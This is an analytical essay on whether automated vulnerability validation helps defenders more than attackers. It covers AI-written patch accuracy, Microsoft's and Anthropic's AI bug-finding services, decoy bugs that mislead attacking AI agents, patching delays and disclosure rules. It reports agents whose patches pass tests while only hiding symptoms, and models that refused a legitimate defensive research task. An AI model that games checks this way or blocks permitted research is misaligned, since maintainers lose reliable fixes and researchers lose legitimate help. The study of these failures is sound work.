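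| System | Passed the automatic checks | Correct on closer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 flaws | 33 of the 53 (62%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 flaws | 31 of the 57 (54%) |
| ContraFix | 92% of 200 flaws | 58% of the passing patches |

Reviewers therefore rejected between 38% and 46% of the apparent successes. The true share of bad patches from the first two agents may be higher, because Zhang and colleagues ran each agent three times and counted a flaw as fixed if any run produced a correct patch. ContraFix's strongest competitor did much worse, with 69% of its passing patches incorrect.

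People also write incomplete fixes. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. Comparing this rate with the AI agents' rate is unfair to the agents, because maintainers had not yet reviewed their patches, but the gap is large.

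Zhang and colleagues sorted the bad patches by what was wrong with them:

- Some hid the symptom. Where a program could loop forever, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the cause of the endless loop in place.
- Others closed only the path that the proof used. One turned on most of the protections a parser needed but left out a critical setting.
- A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, which the tests did not check.
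- Some introduced new bugs, such as memory that the program never released.
- Others showed a lack of background knowledge. In Wireshark, agents trusted the length that a network packet stated for itself over the length the program had verified, much like the original mistake in the photo parser.

Fixing a flaw without breaking anything else is harder still in software built around language models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that on average 72.3% of generated patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. Agents tended to filter out the particular bad text they had seen instead of fixing the underlying problem, which was that the program treated the model's output as safe.

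An incorrect patch can be worse than no patch. Once the project accepts it, maintainers close the report even though the flaw remains, and the published change shows attackers where to look.

#### Stricter checks

ContraFix tries to avoid this by comparing inputs that barely work with inputs that barely fail. In one program, a call with 62 arguments was harmless and a call with 63 overran the available memory. From this difference, the agent inferred that the program needed to reserve more space. A less informed patch might have blocked only the input in the proof. For the photo parser, the equivalent would be one photo whose caption exactly fits the file and another whose caption has a stated length one byte too long.

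In the AI Cyber Challenge, the more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or used a model to critique the patch. The top two teams got about 84% and 79% of their patches right. One team that fuzzed every patch for five minutes got all of its patches right, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to which flaws it happened to patch. Two teams got only 32% and 23% right, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two projects.

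Stricter checks help most against incomplete fixes because they run more attacks. They do little to catch wrong colors unless someone has written a color test.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using models to write the patches cost $341, and human review took two person-weeks, or 80 hours. Pesoli and colleagues assume an expert costs at least $100 an hour. At that rate, the review would cost $8,000, more than 20 times as much as writing the patches.

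### Stronger systems in 2026

Later systems make far fewer false reports, at least in their developers' own tests. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described MDASH, a system in which more than 100 specialized AI agents find suspected flaws, debate them and try to prove that they are real. It found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private test driver and reported no false ones. In older versions of two Windows components, it found 96% and 100% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had confirmed over five years.

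Twenty-one successes out of 21 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 87%. The models may also have learned about some of the old Windows flaws in training. The planted flaws are better evidence because the driver had never been public.

Microsoft has since used MDASH on other people's software. Fifty-nine reports to the Linux developers led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). In a separate pilot, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

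People still did part of the validation. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the AI system scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a solution. The team spent about two days on each project, or one day for every eight reports. By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws but released only 14 of the fixes.

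The pilot's fix rate of 56% is much higher than the 12% for Anthropic's findings, which suggests that maintainers fix more when reports arrive confirmed and with a proposed solution. The pilot also had advantages that would be hard to repeat for hundreds of projects. All six projects were already receiving money from a GitHub security fund, and they averaged no more than a few dozen reports each. Even so, a Netty maintainer who took part said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

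Lbath and colleagues looked for such effects across the industry. They conclude that AI agents had found, confirmed and patched real vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025. Yet the time from report to fix has not changed noticeably in the records of about 1,400 privately reported flaws. They also found no clear change in the time from disclosure to attack, although VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 show the median falling.

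If each repair took as long as before, defenders completed more repairs in 2026, because the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled that year. But repair times can look better than they are because they leave out reports that nobody has fixed yet.

### Whether automatic proofs help attackers

The most serious objection to automated validation is that attackers can use it too. Lbath and colleagues study four tasks. Three of them, finding flaws, confirming them and checking patches, can serve both sides, while the fourth, writing patches, is mainly useful for defense. A system that proves a flaw is exploitable has produced at least the beginnings of an exploit. In Microsoft's Linux project, for example, the researchers produced 59 reports and also eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

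The extra help for attackers depends on how much the proof demonstrates. DARPA asked only for an input that made the program misbehave, such as a crash. Attackers would still have to turn that input into a reliable exploit, which is most of the work when the target is a well-protected browser. An Antiproof oracle is stricter and accepts a proof only if the attacker has gained something. For a simple web flaw, such as one that returns a server's private files, the proof and the exploit may be nearly the same.

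Defenders sometimes have to investigate a bug beyond the initial crash to decide what to fix first. SyzScope found that many Linux bugs were more dangerous than their first symptom suggested. Pesoli and colleagues accept this need and describe exploits in defensive work mainly as evidence of impact, which helps maintainers set priorities.

Publishing the proofs is riskier than creating them. *Ulysses* estimates that about half of the published advisories for real projects lack a proof of exploitability. Publishing the missing proofs would help companies test whether they are vulnerable, but it would also save attackers the work that Google's analysts saw exploit_agent doing. Even an unpublished collection is dangerous if stolen, because it would give the thief confirmed flaws and working proofs that need no further validation.

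#### Cheap checks for both sides

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten of 1,000 candidates are exploitable, so the attacker needs 91 checks to find one and the defender needs 910 to find them all. If each check costs $175, the attacker pays about $16,000 and the defender about $159,000. If automation reduces the cost per check to $2, the attacker pays $182 and the defender $1,820.

The defender still does ten times as much work, but most companies could easily afford $1,820. Cheap validation therefore removes much of the disadvantage described in premise 3, even though attackers benefit from it in the same proportion. The outcome then depends on who finishes first and whether the defender can fix the confirmed flaws.

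#### What defenders have that attackers don't

Companies that keep their source code private can give it to their own tools, while attackers have to work from the finished program or the live website. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but maintainers still have a working build, a set of tests and a better idea of what the software is supposed to do. Comparing ReproBench's 5.3% with the AI Cyber Challenge's 86% gives some idea of how much a ready-made build helps, although the two tests used different models and tasks.

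Defenders can also run the checks before release. In some of DARPA's challenges, the systems had to examine only a recent change to the code, and 15 of the 22 flaws that they found and the fuzzer missed were in those challenges. A maintainer can have a machine examine each change and reject it if the machine finds a flaw. Attackers then have no vulnerable version to attack and no patch to study, and users have no fix to install. This use of automated validation favors defenders more clearly than any other, but it doesn't address flaws in software that people already run.

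Some AI companies try to reserve the strongest tools for defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that scans customers' code and returns the findings without giving them direct access to the model. This makes misuse harder, but attackers have other options. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents could already find and confirm real flaws without human help before the restricted models of 2026 appeared, and within months models that anyone can download could do both with comparable autonomy. They do not report the same for patching, so attackers may be getting the tools they need sooner than volunteer maintainers.

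### Where the queue goes next

Maintainers can use the time they save on validation to review patches, which somebody still has to do. According to SecurityWeek, a person must approve every fix in Anthropic's scanning service before it is deployed. That seems wise, because many patches pass the tests but are wrong. After approval, the maintainers have to prepare a release, and users have to install it.

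Suppose a small team has 40 hours a week and receives 100 candidate flaws in that time, 20 of them real. A person takes an hour to check each candidate and another three hours to fix a real flaw, review the change and release it.

| What machines do | Real flaws fixed per week | Real flaws left over per week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 15 |
| Check every candidate correctly | 13 | 7 |
| Also write patches that halve the repair time | 20 | 0 |
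| The same, but 40% of the patches are wrong and people have to redo them | 15 | 5 |
| Write only correct patches, but twice as many real flaws arrive | 27 | 13 |

Automating the checks alone nearly triples the number of fixes, but the backlog keeps growing, and it now consists of confirmed flaws. If 40% of machine-written patches are wrong, using them adds only one or two fixes a week, because people spend almost as much time reviewing and redoing them as they would have spent writing their own. The scenario in the last row is also likely, since anyone who can confirm findings automatically has less reason to limit how many they look for.

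More computing power alone doesn't get fixes reviewed and released. In 2026, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for its models to organizations that help open-source maintainers, compared with $4 million in direct donations through Project Glasswing. Credits pay for finding and confirming vulnerabilities and drafting fixes, while donations can also pay people to review and release the fixes.

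Automated validation narrows the gap most for a company that scans its own code before release, has good tests and written security rules, and can install its own fixes. It can also limit its searches to what its staff can review. For a volunteer project that receives machine-confirmed reports from strangers, automated validation removes false alarms but leaves a longer queue of real flaws to review and fixes to release. The project may end up worse off if confirmed flaws, with proofs attached, become public faster than the maintainers can fix them.

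## Other changes that would shift the balance

Automation helps defenders do their existing work faster. Other measures could help even if checking stayed slow, by leaving fewer flaws in the software, wasting more of the attackers' effort, or shortening the time in which an exploit works. They weaken different parts of the argument, and different people pay for them:

| Measure | What it weakens | Who pays most |
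|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Premises 1 and 4: fewer flaws for attackers to use and defenders to fix | Developers of the software |
| Decoy flaws | Premise 2: failed attempts take attackers more work | Developers, and researchers who look for flaws in order to report them |
| Faster installation | Premise 4: fixes take effect sooner | Companies that run the software |
| Early access to AI models | Premise 1: defenders can remove flaws before attackers find them | Defenders without access |
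| New disclosure rules | Premises 2 and 3: fewer hints for attackers, fewer reports at once for maintainers | Finders and maintainers |

### Fewer flaws to find

If the photo parser were written in ordinary Rust, it would stop instead of reading past the end of the buffer. An attacker could still crash it but couldn't read other users' data, so nobody would have to find, confirm and fix that leak.

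Google has tried this on a large scale with Android, focusing on new code instead of rewriting old code. Memory-safety vulnerabilities, such as out-of-bounds reads and writes, fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). According to the security vendor ThreatDown, their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over that period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. The industry norm is about 70%.

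Android's memory-safety flaws fell by almost four-fifths, from 223 in 2019 to just under 50 in 2024. If these were 76% and 24% of all its flaws, other flaws rose from about 70 to around 150, and the total fell by only about a third. Rust doesn't prevent mistakes such as showing a private album to the wrong user, and researchers may also have looked harder for other kinds of flaw.

Android still needs a lot of fixes. The November 2026 update fixed 216 vulnerabilities of all kinds, including a critical one that could let an attacker run code without any action by the phone's owner (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). The October updates fixed only 25 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*), so the monthly counts don't show a trend.

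Vander Stoep uses a single near miss to estimate how much safer Rust is than C and C++. Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million, compared with around 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. An estimate based on one case is very uncertain, but even the upper 95% confidence bound is about one per million lines, roughly 1,000 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code.

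The near miss was a buffer overflow in an image library, much like the photo parser. Developers can turn off some of Rust's checks where they need direct control of memory, and they do so in about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google fixed the flaw before release, and attackers couldn't have exploited it on most phones anyway. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, had put blocked-off memory around the buffer, so an overflow would have crashed the program. Protections like this can make a class of flaws much less useful to attackers without changing the programming language.

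For new code, switching to Rust may even save money. Google's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they roll back medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. But they have had years to learn Rust, and a company with a lot of C code and few Rust programmers would save less at first. It could start with the code that handles data from untrusted sources, as Google did when it replaced the parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome.

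Memory-safe languages reduce the number of flaws in new code, though they don't remove flaws from old code. In the earlier backlog example, new code added 20 flaws a week, as many as the smaller team could repair. If 70% were memory-safety flaws and the company wrote all its new code in Rust, that code would add only about six a week, and the team could gradually clear its backlog.

### Decoys that waste attackers' time

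*Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) proposes defending software by adding large numbers of bugs that look exploitable but aren't. The idea resembles chaff, the strips of foil that military aircraft drop to confuse enemy radar.

In the earlier example with ten exploitable flaws, adding 9,000 false reports gave both sides about ten times as much work. If the false reports came from decoys, a defender who knew which reports to ignore could skip them. Only the attacker would then have more to check, and the attacker's tenfold advantage would disappear.

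The researchers' system creates a decoy in three steps:

1. It runs the program on sample inputs and looks for bytes that the program reads but hasn't yet used to make any decision.
2. It adds code that overflows a buffer when some of those bytes have a particular value.
3. It makes the overflow harmless, either by letting it reach only a variable that the program never really uses, or by restricting what it can write to safe values.

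The system then disguises the decoy by passing the unused variable through several other functions, or by spreading the restrictions over distant parts of the program. For example, one part sets half of a number to zero and another part sets the other half to zero. An attacker has to find both to see that the result is always zero.

Hu and colleagues added thousands of these bugs to the web server nginx, the file-identification program file and the audio library libFLAC. All three still handled ordinary test inputs correctly. They then fuzzed versions with about 1,000 decoys each for 24 hours. The fuzzer hit 55 decoys in nginx, 350 in file and 315 in libFLAC. In libFLAC it counted 1,275 supposedly different crashes, so an attacker would also have had many duplicates to sort out. A common triage tool rated every decoy as exploitable or probably exploitable. No human attackers took part, so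 the experiment doesn't show how long the decoys would delay a skilled attacker.

The method has serious limits. It works only for programs distributed without their source code, which would reveal the decoys. Many decoys crash the program when triggered. Nginx can tolerate this because it restarts crashed processes, but software that has to keep running cannot. Hu and colleagues did not try to make the decoys resemble natural bugs, so attackers could learn to recognize them.

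A mistake could turn a decoy into a real vulnerability. The safety of some decoys depends on the details of one memory allocator, and the researchers admit they may have missed a case. In 2018 they described the bugs as "provably" non-exploitable, but the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Towards Deceptive Defense in Software Security with Chaff Bugs* (2022), does not use that word.

#### A test against AI agents

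Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, tested a different kind of decoy against AI agents. (They are not the group that studied DARPA's competition.) They first examined 300 searches for flaws by the model Qwen3.8-Flash. On average, it formed 32 hypotheses per search, began checking 24 and abandoned 63% of those checks before reaching a conclusion. Checking a hypothesis took about 11 times as long as forming one, and checking took up about 74% of the search time. The true share may be lower, because the researchers counted ambiguous steps as checking. Even so, premise 2 looks weaker for AI agents, since they often do a lot of work before giving up on an idea.

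RedHerring, a research system, adds code that seems to lead from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation. The program performs the operation only if the input solves a certain equation. The equation has no solution, but this is hard for the attacker to prove.

A tiny version of the problem is to find a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Anyone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can quickly prove that no such number exists, because its square would have to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and squares leave only 0 or 1. In RedHerring, the number in place of 21 has about 617 digits and is the product of two secret primes. The defender knows the primes and can give the quick proof. The best known method for anyone else is to work out the primes, which is infeasible for a number that large.

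Because the dangerous code can never run, these decoys cause no crashes. They can also work in open-source software, since reading the equation doesn't reveal the primes.

Zhang and colleagues put five decoys into each of 70 versions of open-source projects, and gave agents using five freely downloadable models three hours per version. The agents confirmed between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real flaws than in the same code without decoys. Qwen3.8-Flash had the largest reduction, and it was still 37.2% when the researchers warned the model about possible decoys. The warning also made the model find fewer flaws in code without decoys, perhaps because it became too suspicious of real ones.

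The decoys placed a modest burden on the defender. Preparing all the decoys took 30 hours, and inserting five into a project took a little over an hour. The programs ran less than 1% slower, but their source code grew by almost 14%, and developers would have to maintain the extra code.

An attacker could make up for the decoys by searching longer. If discoveries grew in proportion to time, the search would need to be 1.6 to 2.5 times as long. That is a useful delay but not much of a deterrent if a search costs only a few hundred dollars.

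The protection may also be weaker in practice. The warned agent wasn't told what the decoys looked like, but an attacker who has read the paper could tell an agent to ignore code that compares its input with an enormous constant. The agent might then miss real flaws in encryption software, but a photo parser rarely needs such a number. The researchers also removed each project's version history, which could show when somebody added decoys to a public project. They ran each test only once.

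Decoy flaws would also hinder friendly researchers. Many open-source projects depend on outsiders to find their flaws, and an outsider's AI agent would waste as much time on decoys as an attacker's. An agent that can't tell whether a decoy is a real flaw may report it anyway, adding to the false reports that maintainers receive. Decoys therefore suit a company that searches for its own flaws and can set its tools to skip the decoys.

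Defenders can also set traps for AI agents on a live network. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) describes disguising valuable systems, trapping agents in loops, and planting bait. The bait may be the most useful of these, because an attacker who mistakenly takes it alerts the defender.

### Faster installation

In Lohn and Jackson's model, installing fixes faster helped defenders more than any other single change, but companies have recently become slower. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarizes Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers 13,000 organizations. Those organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to install a fix everywhere rose from 32 days to 43, while attackers needed about four days in the BeyondTrust and PaperCut cases.

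The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI bug-finding. Verizon attributes the slowdown to the growing number of vulnerabilities. According to *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, the median organization faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before. If the flaws in CISA's catalog increased by the same proportion, a company that used to fix 38 out of 100 would now fix 39 out of 150, falling behind even though it patched as much as before.

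*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) interprets the figures in much the same way. Abbasi writes for Qualys, a security vendor that analyzed more than a billion patching records for Verizon.

#### Why some companies stay behind

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They argue that such companies may be acting rationally. Skilled attackers have been scarce, so most companies have escaped serious attacks. When a breach does happen, customers suffer much of the harm. Many companies therefore increase their security spending only after an attack.

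Defenders can have confirmation of a flaw and a patch for it and still be breached, as Equifax, a credit reporting company, was in 2017. That March, the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious vulnerability. The US government directly alerted Equifax, whose staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed until the end of July and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

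Equifax didn't know where all its software was, although it had ranked the flaw correctly and didn't have to validate anything. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools, and the company had not finished either. AI could help by keeping such an inventory up to date and ruling out flaws in features that a company doesn't use. Murphy and Stone expect this help to reach trailing-edge companies late, because each would have to adapt the tools to its own mixture of old systems.

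A slow supplier can also delay a careful company's patches. After Heartbleed, companies could quickly update ordinary web servers, but owners of industrial control systems and network equipment that contained the same faulty library had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Some of those manufacturers had gone out of business.

Automatic updates avoid many of these delays because nobody has to notice the patch, rank it or remember the server. The main drawback is the risk of an outage like the NSA's. A company can reduce that risk by updating a few machines first and waiting a day or two before updating the rest, which would still take far less than 43 days.

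When no update is available, a filter in front of the system can sometimes block the attack. A reader's comment on Schneier's post lists this "virtual patching" among Madhavapeddy's proposals. For the photo site, the filter could reject any photo whose caption length exceeds the size of the file. This would make the site safer within minutes, but only from attacks that the filter's developers had anticipated.

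### A head start for defenders

AI companies can also give defenders their strongest models first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the company has since enlisted 11 firms in a program to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems. These systems are a good test of the idea because their owners often can't install fixes quickly.

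A head start helps defenders only if they can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers have a similar model. If the fix takes 90 days and the median company needs another 43 to install it, half of all companies are still exposed after more than four months. A lead may not last much longer than that. Two OpenAI models succeeded in AISI's harder network test within eight months of Mythos Preview's success in the easier one. Downloadable models matter more to attackers because nobody can withdraw access to them. Lbath and colleagues found that these models caught up within months at finding and confirming flaws.

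A lead of a few months is long enough for a well-equipped company such as Mozilla to fix many flaws. Open-source maintainers as a whole have used the time much less effectively. At their recent rate of about 100 patches a month, they would need more than three and a half years to patch all the findings from Anthropic that they hadn't patched by November. Some of those findings won't need a patch, but no lead is likely to last three and a half years.

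Restricting access also excludes some defenders. According to the same comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy wrote that small maintainers had no access to the strongest models, and asked Project Glasswing to include the OCaml team. Safeguards can also hinder defensive research. Zhang and colleagues left Claude and GPT out of the RedHerring tests because those models refused the task, while the downloadable models did it. Companies could reduce these problems by verifying defenders and giving small projects early access, but every additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely.

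### New rules for disclosure

The usual 45 days of silence after a patch protect users only if attackers can't easily work out the flaw from the patch. That was already doubtful in 2025. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from their published descriptions and the projects' change histories.

#### Shorter embargoes

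The case for giving maintainers less than the usual 90 days to fix a flaw is that somebody else may find it in the meantime. The comment on Schneier's post also cites an M-Trends report, from the security company Mandiant, which found that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before there was a patch. But a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull that average down a lot. VulnCheck's median was 80 days after publication.

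Shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 seems likely to do more harm than good until maintainers can work faster. If finders published every flaw after 30 days, fixed or not, they would avoid fewer than 40% of the rediscoveries in Herr and colleagues' data for Chrome and Android, because the rest came within the first month. If maintainers worked at the speed of the Linux developers that Bai and colleagues studied, more than half of the flaws would become public without a fix. Maintainers might hurry to meet the deadline, but hurried patches are more likely to be wrong.

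The 45 days of silence after the patch are easier to give up. Tools such as exploit_agent start from the patch, so silence mainly hinders attackers without good tools. It also makes it harder for companies to judge whether they are affected. Finders could publish a full description with the patch and hold back only the working proof of concept for a few weeks.

Madhavapeddy also proposes developing fixes in private and releasing them continuously, which would shorten the time between the first hint of a flaw and the release of its fix. Given his experience with the OCaml library, this makes sense for serious flaws. But fewer people can review a private fix, and a chat service or mailing list can leak the same hints as a public repository.

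#### Batching

Vendors can release many fixes together on a fixed date, as Google does for Android. Companies then have one update to test instead of 216, but on a monthly schedule, finished fixes wait about two weeks on average. Attackers can't see the waiting fixes if the code is private, but they often can in an open-source project, because developers may add a fix to the public code well before the next release. Open-source projects would therefore do better to release serious fixes immediately and batch only the minor ones.

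Fixing similar flaws together also helps defenders. According to Murphy and Stone, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, in 2025, and Chinese state attackers began exploiting a similar, unpatched flaw within days. Searching for related mistakes before releasing a patch would delay the first fix slightly but give attackers fewer clues to unfixed flaws.

#### Limits on reports

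Finders could also limit the reports they send to what maintainers can handle. CIS blames excessive backlogs for the closure of bug bounty programs at curl and HackerOne, a company that manages such programs for others. The small team in the earlier example could fix only five flaws a week when it had to check every candidate itself. If finders instead sent it 13 confirmed reports a week, the most serious first, it could fix all of them.

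The objection to this limit is that the finder holds a growing collection of unfixed flaws, which attackers could steal or discover for themselves. Maintainers also can't warn users about a flaw they haven't heard of. But a report that nobody has time to read doesn't protect users either, so the limit does little harm while the maintainers are fully occupied. It does much more harm if the finder ranks the flaws badly, because a serious one could wait for months behind minor ones. A finder could reduce this risk by sending a brief list of all the flaws it has found, with full reports only for those the maintainers choose to work on next.
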